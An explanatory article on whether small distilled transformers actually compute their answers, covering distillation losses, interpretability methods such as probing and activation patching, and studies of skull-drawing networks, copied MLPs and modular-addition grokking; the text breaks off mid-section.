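# Does a small distilled transformer really compute its answers? The evidence and how to check it

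## What distillation is, and what would count as computing an answer

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, so it answers faster and costs less to run, and it often scores close to the teacher on standard tests. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave the method its name and usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They proposed treating a trained network's knowledge as the mapping it has learned from inputs to outputs, regardless of how the network computes it. People tend to identify this knowledge with the network's parameter values, which makes it hard to see how a network of another shape could hold the same knowledge.

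That view makes distillation possible, but it leaves open how the student produces its answers. A student that matches its teacher on a set of addition problems may work out the sums, or it may have learned many cues that happen to point to the right answers. Both kinds of student can give the same answers while the problems resemble the training data, but their answers diverge when the problems change. To tell which kind they have, researchers have to look inside the student.

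### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or symbols. The prompt "27+35=" might be split into four tokens: 27, +, 35 and =. The model represents each token as a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers.

Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions, so a head at the "=" can fetch information about the 35. The MLP works on each position separately. Each of its many neurons responds to some pattern in the vector and, when active, adds a fixed direction to the layer's output. Heads and MLPs add to the vector rather than overwrite it, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector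 at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities.

Arithmetic is a fair example of how attention heads and MLPs divide the work. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four open language models, none of them trained specially on arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, and MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer there. Researchers call the subset of components that carries out a task a circuit. When Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, the model kept 96% of its performance by their measure.

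### The distillation loss

Ordinary training gives a model only the right answer to each example. Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's full probability distribution over answers, known as soft labels. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good image classifier shown a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. The ratios among the wrong answers carry information about how the teacher generalises, which the label "BMW" alone does not contain.

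The trouble is that a confident teacher gives the wrong answers probabilities so close to zero that they hardly affect training. The remedy is to divide every logit z by a number T, the temperature, before converting the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T)

A higher T flattens the distribution. The student's logits go through the same formula at the same T during training, and the student returns to T = 1 afterwards. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the teacher's distribution p to the student's distribution q:

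KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ p(i) · ln( p(i)/q(i) )

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they become more different. Many descriptions give the loss as a cross-entropy instead. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, show that this makes no difference, because the cross-entropy is the KL divergence plus the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which the student cannot change.

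Suppose a teacher and a half-trained student are each given 27+35 and three candidate answers: 62, which is correct; 52, which comes from forgetting to carry; and 61, which is a plain slip. The teacher's logits for these answers, in that order, are 6, 3 and 0, and the student's are 6, 0 and 3.

| Answer | Teacher's logit | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 3 | Student's logit | Student, T = 1 | Student, T = 3 |
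|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 6 | 0.950 | 0.665 | 6 | 0.950 | 0.665 |
| 52 | 3 | 0.047 | 0.245 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.090 |
| 61 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.090 | 3 | 0.047 | 0.245 |

Training on the right answer alone would score these two models identically, since both give 62 a probability of 0.950. The KL divergence does separate them, at 0.135 for T = 1 and 0.155 for T = 3, but the gradients on individual logits matter more than this small change. The gradient of the loss with respect to a student's logit is (q − p)/T. For the answer 52, that is −0.045 at T = 1 and −0.052 at T = 3. Hinton and colleagues multiply the soft-label term by T², because its gradients otherwise shrink roughly as 1/T² relative to those of any term for the right answer. With that factor, the gradient at T = 3 becomes −0.46, about ten times the gradient at T = 1. At very high temperatures, the procedure amounts to minimizing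 the squared difference between the student's logits and the teacher's.

Soft labels can transfer a lot from teacher to student. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large teacher network made 67 test errors, and a smaller student network trained in the ordinary way made 146. The student made 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's soft labels at a temperature of 20. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected one parameter, the student's overall bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s only from the teacher's probabilities on other digits.

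Such results don't establish that the student has learned the teacher's method. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, attribute part of the gains to regularisation: soft labels give a smoother training signal, which would help a student whatever it did internally.

### Soft labels, the teacher's text and the student's own text

Language models produce output one token at a time, each depending on the tokens before it, so developers can choose what to take from the teacher.

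Developers can train the student on soft labels at every position of some fixed text, which requires access to the teacher's probabilities. Or they can have the teacher write responses and train the student on these as on any other text, with one correct token per position, which requires only the text. Fang and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1 as a prominent example of this second method. Smaller models were trained to reproduce its written solutions, including the reasoning steps.

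Both routes share a weakness. The student trains on well-formed prefixes it did not write, but in use it has to continue from its own, including any mistakes. Song and Zheng quote a worst-case result from imitation learning in which the total error from a small error rate grows with the square of the number of steps, so a solution twice as long can accumulate four times the error. On-policy distillation, the subject of their survey, is meant to address this. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher supplies its next-token probabilities at each point the student reached. If the student goes wrong in line three, it gets guidance on how to continue from that mistake. The quality of the guidance depends on how well the teacher can continue from a mistake it would not have made itself.

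Whether a student is trained on bare answers or written reasoning affects where to look for a computation. A student trained to give bare answers has to do all its computation in one pass through its layers. A student trained on written reasoning can write down an intermediate result and use it later, so part of the computation may happen in the text. But the text may also be mostly an imitation of the teacher's style. Song and Zheng note that a student can closely imitate how its teacher answers and still be less competent, and Fang and colleagues warn that copying a teacher's reasoning exactly can put surface form ahead of the structure of the argument.

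Some methods also penalise differences between the teacher's hidden states and the student's. Without such a term, none of these losses measures how the student arrives at its output.

### A table, a bag of heuristics and a rule

A lookup table is one of at least three ways to get from "27+35=" to 62. It stores each problem with its answer and performs no addition. To cover every pair of numbers from 10 to 99, it needs 8,100 entries.

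Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama3-8B does arithmetic with a collection of heuristics. One neuron, for example, responds strongly to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. On 226 − 68, it slightly raises the logit of 158, along with those of nearby numbers. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as one of the numbers in the problem falling in a certain range, and 158 gets the highest logit because the neurons' small contributions add up there. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of that layer's neurons, were enough for correct answers, and the researchers could assign 91% of these neurons to recognisable types of heuristic. They concluded that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised sums.

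The third way is the rule children learn at school. They add the units, 7+5 = 12, write 2 and carry 1, then add the tens and the carry, 2+3+1 = 6. The carry is an intermediate variable, a quantity that anyone using this rule must work out before reaching the answer.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gave the classic reason to doubt that a test could tell these apart by answers alone. He was arguing against the idea that a machine counts as intelligent if it can hold a sensible conversation. Imagine that programmers write down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. The interrogator types a sentence. The machine searches its list for conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one, and types out the next line. The interrogator replies, the machine narrows the search to conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on until the hour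 is up. The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers.

An obvious objection is that the list would be too large to build. Block's own rough and partly arbitrary figures put it at 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that his argument needs the machine to be logically possible, not buildable. That may be enough for a conceptual claim about intelligence, but for an actual student the size of the table matters a great deal. A table of 8,100 sums is small enough for a network to store, so a perfect score on two-digit addition is weak evidence about the method used. A table for multiplying two twenty-digit numbers would need nearly 10⁴⁰ entries, so no network could pass a test on a random sample of those by storing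 the answers. A large problem space does not rule out heuristics so easily, since a few thousand neurons with broad, overlapping patterns can cover an enormous number of cases. Testing on problems kept out of training has the same limit. It can expose a student that stored its training examples, but it may miss one whose cues also hold in the held-out problems.

Block's conclusion about intelligence remains in dispute. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) argues that one could obtain the giant table by mechanically optimising an intelligent program, so it is no longer obvious that the table lacks intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies instead that the evidence against the machine lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. With distillation, one can build a small version of McDermott's case by running a teacher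 on all 8,100 sums and storing the results. Whatever we call that table, looking up 27+35 in it involves no addition, because the teacher did the adding beforehand.

### What real computation means here

A distilled student really computes an answer, in the sense that matters here, when it uses internal states that represent the task's intermediate quantities, causally affect the output, and combine by a rule that holds on new inputs. It is matching surface patterns when it gets its answer from input cues that correlate with the right answer in the training data but do not determine it.

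The definition draws on work about what it takes for a physical system to carry out an algorithm. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) represent an algorithm as a set of variables with arrows between them. A network implements the algorithm if its internal states can be matched to the variables so that changing a state has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm. Their running example is a task with two pairs of objects, where the goal is to decide whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, is also the relation within the second. The natural algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for whether each pair matches, and compares them. In earlier work, Geiger and other researchers found this structure in a trained network. They could not find it in sets of individual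 neurons, but found it after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer so that each variable corresponded to directions running across many neurons.

Geiger and colleagues also set out three conditions for an internal state to represent something, such as a carry in addition. The state must contain information about whether the units add up to ten or more, and the model must use that information to produce its answer. The state must also be able to misrepresent the carry. It must be possible for it to indicate "no carry" when there is one, which would lead to the corresponding wrong answer.

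The definition above also requires the rule to hold on new inputs, because interventions alone are too permissive a test. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the maps between the network's states and the algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complicated. The claim that a student carries would then have no content. Most researchers respond by allowing only simple maps, usually linear ones, which assumes that networks store quantities as directions. That assumption has a decent record in language models but has not been proved. Testing on new inputs follows Geiger and colleagues, who think an algorithm is worth attributing to a system when it helps predict what the system will do with inputs nobody has tried. This requirement works well together with the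 linear restriction.

Real computation in this sense comes in degrees. A student may hold a usable carry for nine sums out of ten and fail on the rest, or handle two digits but not three. The heuristics in Llama3-8B are an intermediate case. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 tracks a quantity relevant to the answer, but only coarsely, and the neurons don't follow a single shared rule. The definition also depends on the task. A student can compute sums but complete names by matching patterns, so we can only say whether a model really computes with respect to a particular task.

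A shortcut is any method of reaching the answer that skips the expected steps, and some shortcuts are exact. For example, someone who adds the numbers from 1 to 100 by multiplying 50 by 101 has taken a shortcut but still computed the sum.

### Three questions about a student

"Does the student really compute its answers?" tends to run together three questions that need different evidence.

Does the student compute? This concerns the student alone. One could settle it without ever examining the teacher.

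Finding out whether a student computes as its teacher does requires examining the internals of both models, because matching outputs are a poor guide. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues in which standard distillation often led students to rely on spurious correlations instead of the teacher's way of reasoning. But a difference is not necessarily a defect, since a student might replace the teacher's method with an exact one, even where the teacher relied on stored answers.

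A student's computation may have come from something other than distillation. Many students begin with inherited weights, which are parameters copied from the teacher or left over from earlier training, and these may already contain the circuit. A student might also have learned the same computation from the correct answers alone. Comparing it with a student that had the same starting weights and the same problems but no teacher would help show whether distillation was responsible.

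### The tools and what each can show

A probe is a simple predictor, usually linear, that researchers train to read some quantity off a model's internal states. Nikankin and colleagues trained one for every layer and position of Llama3-8B to predict the correct answer to the sum. The probes succeeded only at the final position and only from layer 16 onwards, which suggests that the later MLPs write the answer there. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

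Researchers use ablation to test whether a behaviour depends on a component. They remove the component's contribution, by setting it either to zero or to its average over many inputs, and see whether the behaviour survives. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. A common measure is the logit difference, the score for the right answer minus the score for a chosen wrong one. Haskins and Adams point out that a difference of x makes the right answer eˣ times as likely as the wrong one. The teacher in the example above has a logit difference of 3 between 62 and 52, so it gives 62 about 20 times the probability of 52. If an ablation cut the difference to 1, that ratio would fall to less than 3. Such a drop shows that the behaviour needs the component, but not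 what the component contributes, because an error in carrying and an error in reading the digits can both make a sum wrong.

Activation patching is more targeted than deleting a state, because researchers replace the state with one from another run of the same model. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its internal states. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite one state with the saved one, and measure how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so any change must have to do with which landmark it is. If a state copied from a working run restores the right answer in a spoiled run, that state was sufficient to do so, whereas if a state copied from a spoiled run breaks a working one, the state it replaced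 was necessary.

All of these methods require some idea of where to look, which sparse autoencoders can help supply. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features, which are directions in the internal states that stand for something recognisable. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that rewrites each internal state as a sum of directions from a large set, with a penalty that keeps all but a few of them at zero for any one input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes this as a form of dictionary learning, in which the directions are the entries and each state is a short combination of them. A crosscoder builds one such dictionary for several models at once. The features found this way are candidates that researchers still have to test. For example, a feature that is active exactly when the units add up to ten or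 more looks like a carry, but researchers need ablation or patching to establish that the model uses it as one.

Steering is the opposite test. Researchers add a feature's direction to the residual stream at a chosen strength and check whether the matching behaviour appears. If adding the supposed carry direction while the model processes 21+34 changed its answer from 55 to 65, that would show that the direction can produce a carry, but not that the model relies on it in ordinary use.

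### Patching the carry in 27+35

As a hypothetical example, suppose a student answers two-digit sums with a single token, and a researcher has found a direction in its residual stream that may hold the carry. The researcher runs the student on 21+34, where the units don't carry, and saves the state along that direction. The researcher then runs the student on 27+35, where the units do carry, and replaces the state along that direction with the saved one, changing nothing else. If the direction holds the carry and the student uses it, the student should now answer 52 instead of 62, because the units digit is still 2 but nothing is carried to the tens.

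That prediction is demanding because 52 is the answer to neither problem. Damage alone would produce scattered errors, and copying the other problem's whole answer would give 55. A false "no carry" should produce 52 specifically, and it is the kind of misrepresentation that Geiger and colleagues require.

The tens digit of 55 is also 5, so this pair of sums would give the same result if the saved state held the finished tens digit, or if it came from a group of heuristic neurons that favour numbers in the fifties. A better source is 41+34 = 75, which also has no carry. If the saved state records whether to carry, it should still turn 62 into 52, while a tens digit or a preference for the seventies should turn it into 72. A source that does carry, such as 48+36 = 84, should leave the answer at 62 if the student carries. The researcher would repeat this over many pairs, including sums absent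 from the training data, and the share of answers that come out as predicted would measure how consistently the state acts as a carry.

A student built on a lookup table has no state that behaves this way, and the findings on Llama3-8B give some reason to expect that a student trained on ordinary text would have none either. But a negative result rules out only this method. For example, a student that turned 27+35 into 30+32 before adding would never need a carry, so all of these predictions would fail even though it computed the sum.

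## Two networks with the same outputs and different insides

A student can match its teacher on every possible input and still work differently inside. Nobody can verify such a match between language models, because they have too many possible inputs to list. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, avoided this problem by studying networks so small that a single picture shows all their outputs.

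### Two ways to draw a skull

Each of these networks takes the position of one pixel (its two coordinates and its distance from the centre) and outputs that pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces an image. Researchers can also make an image of any neuron's activity by shading each pixel according to how active the neuron is there.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more, and the site made a new generation by randomly altering the networks that produced them, sometimes adding neurons and connections. The site set no target. Left-right symmetry appeared by chance in the ancestry of one picture, a skull, long before anything like a face did, and later generations built on it.

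To make the second network, Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network as an ordinary layered one that performs exactly the same computation. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent to output the evolved network's colour at each of the image's 65,536 pixels. This is distillation in a broad sense, with a student as large as its teacher and colours in place of soft labels. The two skull images look identical. With the right weights, the student could have computed the image exactly as its teacher does, but gradient descent found a different solution.

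In the evolved network, symmetrical patterns appear early and persist, and different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The copy's neurons show irregular, patchy patterns through all 12 layers before the output, and only the finished picture is symmetrical.

Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time and redrew the image. In the evolved network, one weight controls the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink, and the image still looks like a skull. In the copy, changing a weight almost always breaks the symmetry, and the distortions don't correspond to any recognisable feature. The researchers hand-picked the printed examples, but they chose ones that show both networks at their best and published the full set.

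### Whether the copy is an imposter

Kumar and colleagues call the second skull an "imposter", because its appearance suggests an orderly construction that it lacks. They propose that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". In such a representation, the network handles a single concept, such as the symmetry of a face, with several disconnected mechanisms (fracture), and mechanisms that ought to be independent interfere with each other (entanglement). They expect this to do most harm where training data are sparse, or where a network has to build something new on what it has learned.

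The copy may still have an orderly structure along directions that combine many neurons, as did the network that Geiger and other researchers had to rotate before they found its variables. Kumar and colleagues re-expressed each layer along its directions of greatest variation, but this made the copy look only slightly tidier. When they varied the copy's weights along random directions, its image still broke up, while the evolved skull changed sensibly. These checks make a hidden order less likely, but random directions would probably miss a specific variable that a targeted search might find.

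The copy may still compute its output even if it is as messy as it looks. Changing a weight produces a new network, and the resulting image shows what that new network draws. This matters for how easily further training could turn the skull into another face, which is the researchers' main concern, but it is poor evidence about how the unaltered network arrives at its colours. Changing a random constant in a badly written but correct tax program would also produce nonsense. The copy apparently doesn't use symmetry, which rules out one method of drawing a skull, but a network that works out the left and right halves separately is still computing them, even if wastefully.

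Failure on new inputs would be better evidence against computation, but the experiment didn't test for it, because the training set contained every pixel in the image. The networks accept any coordinates, so one could redraw both skulls on a finer grid and compare the colours at points between the trained pixels.

It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond tiny networks that each draw one picture. Kumar and colleagues offer the skull networks as an analogy for language models, but their direct evidence about language models is weaker. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 all three times when the items were 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 gets both right. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean it has one general procedure for adding, or just that its training covered more cases.

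The disorder may come from training toward a fixed target rather than from gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley gave Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm a finished image as its target and got more bloated networks than the originals. This possibility is more worrying for distillation, because every student is trained toward a fixed target and so would be at risk.

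### Copying one layer of a language model

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) got a quite different result with part of a real language model. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, they took the MLP from layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, and trained other MLPs of the same design to reproduce its outputs on web text. They counted a teacher neuron as recovered if some student neuron matched both the direction it responds to and the direction it writes, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

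| Neurons in student | Teacher neurons recovered | Recovered neurons as a share of the student's width |
|---|---|---|
| 10,240 (same as teacher) | 72.6% | 73% |
| 5,120 | 28.2% | 56% |
| 2,560 | 6.3% | 25% |
| 1,280 | 0.9% | 7% |

A student of equal width rebuilt most of its teacher's neurons from outputs alone, which the skull copy failed to do. A likely reason is that the outputs contain more information about the neurons here. An MLP's output is a plain sum of its neurons' contributions, and the student had to match 2,560 numbers for every token. The skull copy had to match three numbers per pixel, produced after a dozen layers. Ordinary distillation is closer to the skull case, since it compares only the final outputs of a deep network. Even in the more favourable MLP case, more than a quarter of the teacher's neurons did not reappear in the student, although it had room for all of them.

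As students get narrower, the share of the teacher's neurons they recover falls much faster than their width. A student with 5,120 neurons could in principle copy half of its teacher's neurons but recovered 28%, and one with 1,280 could copy an eighth but recovered under 1%. The outputs deteriorated far less, with the variance that the student failed to reproduce rising from 2.3% at full width to 15.2% at the narrowest. The narrow students mostly kept the teacher's most active neurons and approximated the rest by other means.

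Neuron 4300 in the teacher is an example of those other means. It responds to the opening bracket of an aside, and the student with 2,560 neurons has no close match for it. The student does have a neuron for brackets before citations, but that one pushes the output the wrong way. Most of the teacher neuron's effect comes from student neurons for other punctuation, mainly one for dashes that is active in many of the same places. Shabalin and Piotrowski estimate that this student preserves about 7% of the teacher's neurons in this indirect way, though their test only weakly separates preserved neurons from lost ones. Still, a student can lack a neuron and keep its function, so a neuron-by-neuron comparison will tend to underrate a small student.

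### How closely students match their teachers

Both experiments began with students whose outputs were close to the teacher's, but ordinary students often match their teachers much less closely. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a student's accuracy on new data from its fidelity, which is how often it agrees with its teacher. When the teacher was a small classifier of handwritten digits and the student had the same architecture, the two agreed on more than 99% of test images. With a larger network on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories, agreement was far lower, even when the student had the teacher's architecture and was trained on extra synthetic images. Some of these students were more accurate than their teacher, which was possible only because they did not copy it exactly.

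Lack of capacity cannot explain this, since a student with the same architecture as its teacher can represent the same function. Stanton and colleagues attribute much of it to optimisation, because the students did not fully match their teachers even on the data used for distillation.

Raw agreement rates can also be misleading. In an example from the same paper, two independently trained models with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of cases, because they can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, which happens in at most 30% of cases. Measuring what a student learned from its teacher therefore requires knowing how often a comparable model trained without that teacher would agree with it.

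### Shared mistakes

*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2026) made such comparisons in a study of more than 4,000 models for images, sound and text. One control had no teacher and learned from the correct labels, starting from the teacher's initial weights but seeing the data in a different order. The other was distilled with a uniform distribution, which gives every answer the same probability, in place of the teacher's probabilities. The researchers call this random control distillation, but it involves no random network. It amounts to label smoothing, a standard way to discourage overconfidence, and it keeps the softening effect of distillation while removing everything specific to the teacher.

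On many of the image and sound tasks, the uniform targets gave the best accuracy, so a gain in accuracy after distillation may not come from the teacher's knowledge. On text, however, a small distilled transformer that predicts the next character of Shakespeare was slightly more accurate than either control. It agreed with its teacher on about 82% of characters, compared with 75% for the control without a teacher.

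Compared with the best control, agreement rose by up to 10 percentage points where the teacher was wrong, but by only about 2 where it was right. For a student half as wide as the teacher, the largest increases were 6.3 and 1.9 points, respectively.

The loss function helps explain this. Suppose the loss gives weight α to the teacher and 1 − α to the correct label. At T = 1, the gradient for a wrong answer's score is q − αp, where q is the student's probability for that answer and p is the teacher's. In the 27+35 example, the teacher gives 52 a probability of 0.047 and the student gives it 0.002. With α = 0.9 the gradient is −0.040, so training raises the student's score for 52, whereas the label alone would lower it. For right answers, the label and the teacher mostly move the score in the same direction, so the teacher adds little.

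Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that distillation passes on a teacher's errors disproportionately, and they consider this a safety problem. The comparison exaggerates the disproportion because models trained on the same data already tend to agree where the teacher is right, which leaves less room for agreement to increase there. "Error" is also a harsh word for this task. Nobody can predict every character of Shakespeare, and the teacher gets well under two-thirds of them right, so many of its errors must be sensible guesses that a good student should share.

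A deliberately corrupted teacher avoids the second difficulty. The researchers trained one on text in which "tha" replaced every "the", then counted how models completed "th". The teacher produced "tha" 454 times and "the" 285 times. Its students, at α = 0.9, averaged 436 and 344, while the controls without a teacher averaged 106 and 665, though some of those 106 are presumably the start of words such as "that". No regulariser would produce this mistake, so it must have come from the teacher.

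The view that distillation is mostly regularisation also fails when data are scarce. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) gave students only a fraction of the data their teacher had seen. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, training on labels gave 35% accuracy. Label smoothing added 0.4 percentage points and distillation added 25. With all the data, distillation added only 2. The two studies are fairly consistent, because a teacher that has fitted the student's own training set almost perfectly adds little information beyond the labels, whereas one that has seen ten times as much data adds a lot. Lanzillotta and colleagues also found that their image students' internal representations became similar to the teacher's, as measured by CKA (centred kernel alignment), which scores such similarity from 0 to 1. Two networks can score highly on CKA without taking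 the same steps to an answer.

### When a cue and a rule agree

Distillation data can also favour a different method from the teacher's. *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* (Wu, Lubana and colleagues, 2024), which Haskins and Adams cite, shows this with strings of bits. The teacher learned a hard rule: use some control bits to choose a group of other bits, then report that group's parity (whether its number of 1s is odd or even). The distillation data included a few extra bits whose parity could reveal the answer. When their parity always matched the rule's answer, the student never learned the rule. When it matched only some of the time, the student did learn the rule, but more slowly the more often it matched. This held for a small transformer as well as for plain MLPs.

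In the extreme case, the teacher computes the answer, while the student can match it throughout the distillation data with a method that becomes useless once the extra bits are random. More examples of the same kind would not help, because the rule and the cue give the same answer on all of them. The remedy is to include inputs on which they differ. An extra loss term can also help. Wu and colleagues found that the student learned the hard rule faster when it also had to match how the teacher's outputs respond to small changes in the input, provided that the extra bits were sometimes uninformative.

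Wu and colleagues define a model's mechanism as the input properties its answers depend on, and they test for it by changing those properties one at a time. By that standard the two skull networks share a mechanism, since they give the same colour at every pixel. Kumar and colleagues regard them as profoundly different. Both groups are right about what they measure, but matching outputs are limited evidence of how a network works inside. Agreement on well-chosen inputs can rule out reliance on a particular cue, and agreement on a teacher's peculiar mistakes can show that the teacher influenced the student. Soft labels may let a student recover the teacher's whole function from a limited set of inputs, as some students of modular-addition networks do. Examining the neurons showed whether the second network used the skull's symmetry to draw it, which agreement at every pixel had left open.

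## Modular addition: students of a teacher that memorised and of one that learned the rule

Modular addition is a better test case than the skull pictures because researchers have worked out in detail how a small transformer does it. Addition modulo 113 works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. You add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, so a small network could store every answer, and a researcher can test it on every pair.

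Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these sums. It soon got all its training sums right while still failing on the others. Its accuracy on the others climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". It is convenient for studying distillation because the same training run can produce a teacher that has memorised its sums, if stopped early, or one that has learned the rule, if left to continue.

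### Adding with waves

The trained network places the numbers on a circle. The number a sits at the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k, the frequency, is how many times the numbers wind round the circle between 0 and 113. The network's vector for a contains the point's coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa), which rise and fall in waves as a increases. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113, because that changes the angle by k full turns, which lead back to the same point.

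The network has coordinates rather than angles, so its attention and MLP layers combine them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The output weights then compare the resulting point with the position of every candidate answer c, and the network adds up the comparisons over several frequencies:

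logit(c) = Σₖ αₖ · cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113)

Here αₖ is the strength of each wave. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

On a clock with seven hours, 5 + 4 gives 2. With k = 1, the number 5 sits at (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 sits at (−0.90, −0.43). The identities turn these into (−0.22, 0.97), which is the position of 2. The candidates then score as follows, with every α equal to 1:

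| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Wave with k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one wave, the right answer leads by a margin of 0.38, and a second wave widens the margin to 1.60. Extra waves matter more on the larger clock. There, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as much as the right one, but −0.990 at frequency 35.

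The coordinates of a+b are intermediate variables, as the carry is in the school method, although this method never carries. (A transformer trained on multiplication can also represent digits as waves.)

### Removing frequencies

A Fourier transform rewrites a table of numbers as a sum of waves, so researchers can delete chosen waves and measure the effect on the answers. Nanda and colleagues found that deleting any one of the five key frequencies from the network's logits raised its loss sharply, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, presumably because it removed what was left of memorisation.

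Those ablations only test the shape of the output. Ablations in the MLP were more informative. The researchers identified ten directions there, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. The activity along each direction closely followed cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)), which explained over 90% of its variance. Keeping only these ten directions halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Four more networks with different random starting weights each used a different set of three or four frequencies, and responded to ablation of the logits in the same way. This is one of the clearest known cases of a transformer computing its answers.

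The same analysis explains the delay in grokking. The network had memorised the training sums after about 1,400 passes. The wave circuit then formed gradually while accuracy on new sums stayed low. That accuracy jumped only after about 9,400 passes, when weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removed the memorised solution. A network that fails on new sums may therefore already contain part of the rule.

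Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, studied MLPs trained to add modulo 97 with 30% of the training labels deliberately wrong. The networks got only 0.40% of new sums right. Swaroop then measured the main frequency and phase of each neuron's weights and replaced the weights with ideal waves that matched. The modified networks scored 95.8%. The replacement adds a good deal of structure, but Swaroop used random weights as a control to rule out that the procedure alone produced the result.

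### Three teachers and their students

*Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) used this task to test what information soft labels contain when a teacher has only memorised its training data. Behrens and Zdeborová trained the same kind of one-layer transformer on 3,830 of the 12,769 sums and stopped training at three stages. The earliest teacher answered its training sums correctly but almost no others, the second did slightly better on new sums, and the last had learned the rule completely.

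Each student had the same architecture as its teacher and trained on soft labels for some share of the 3,830 sums its teacher had trained on. The student could then be tested on two kinds of new sum, the rest of those 3,830 and the 8,939 that the teacher had not trained on either. Every student reached 100% accuracy on its own training sums.

At a temperature of 10, students of the earliest teacher learned to reproduce its memorised answers to sums withheld from them, but they did not learn to add. They did better on withheld sums than on sums new to both models, even when they trained on a small share of the teacher's data. As the share grew, their accuracy on withheld sums reached 100%, while their accuracy on sums new to both only approached the teacher's own poor score, although they trained five times as long as the teacher had. Students of the second teacher showed the same pattern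 with a more abrupt rise.

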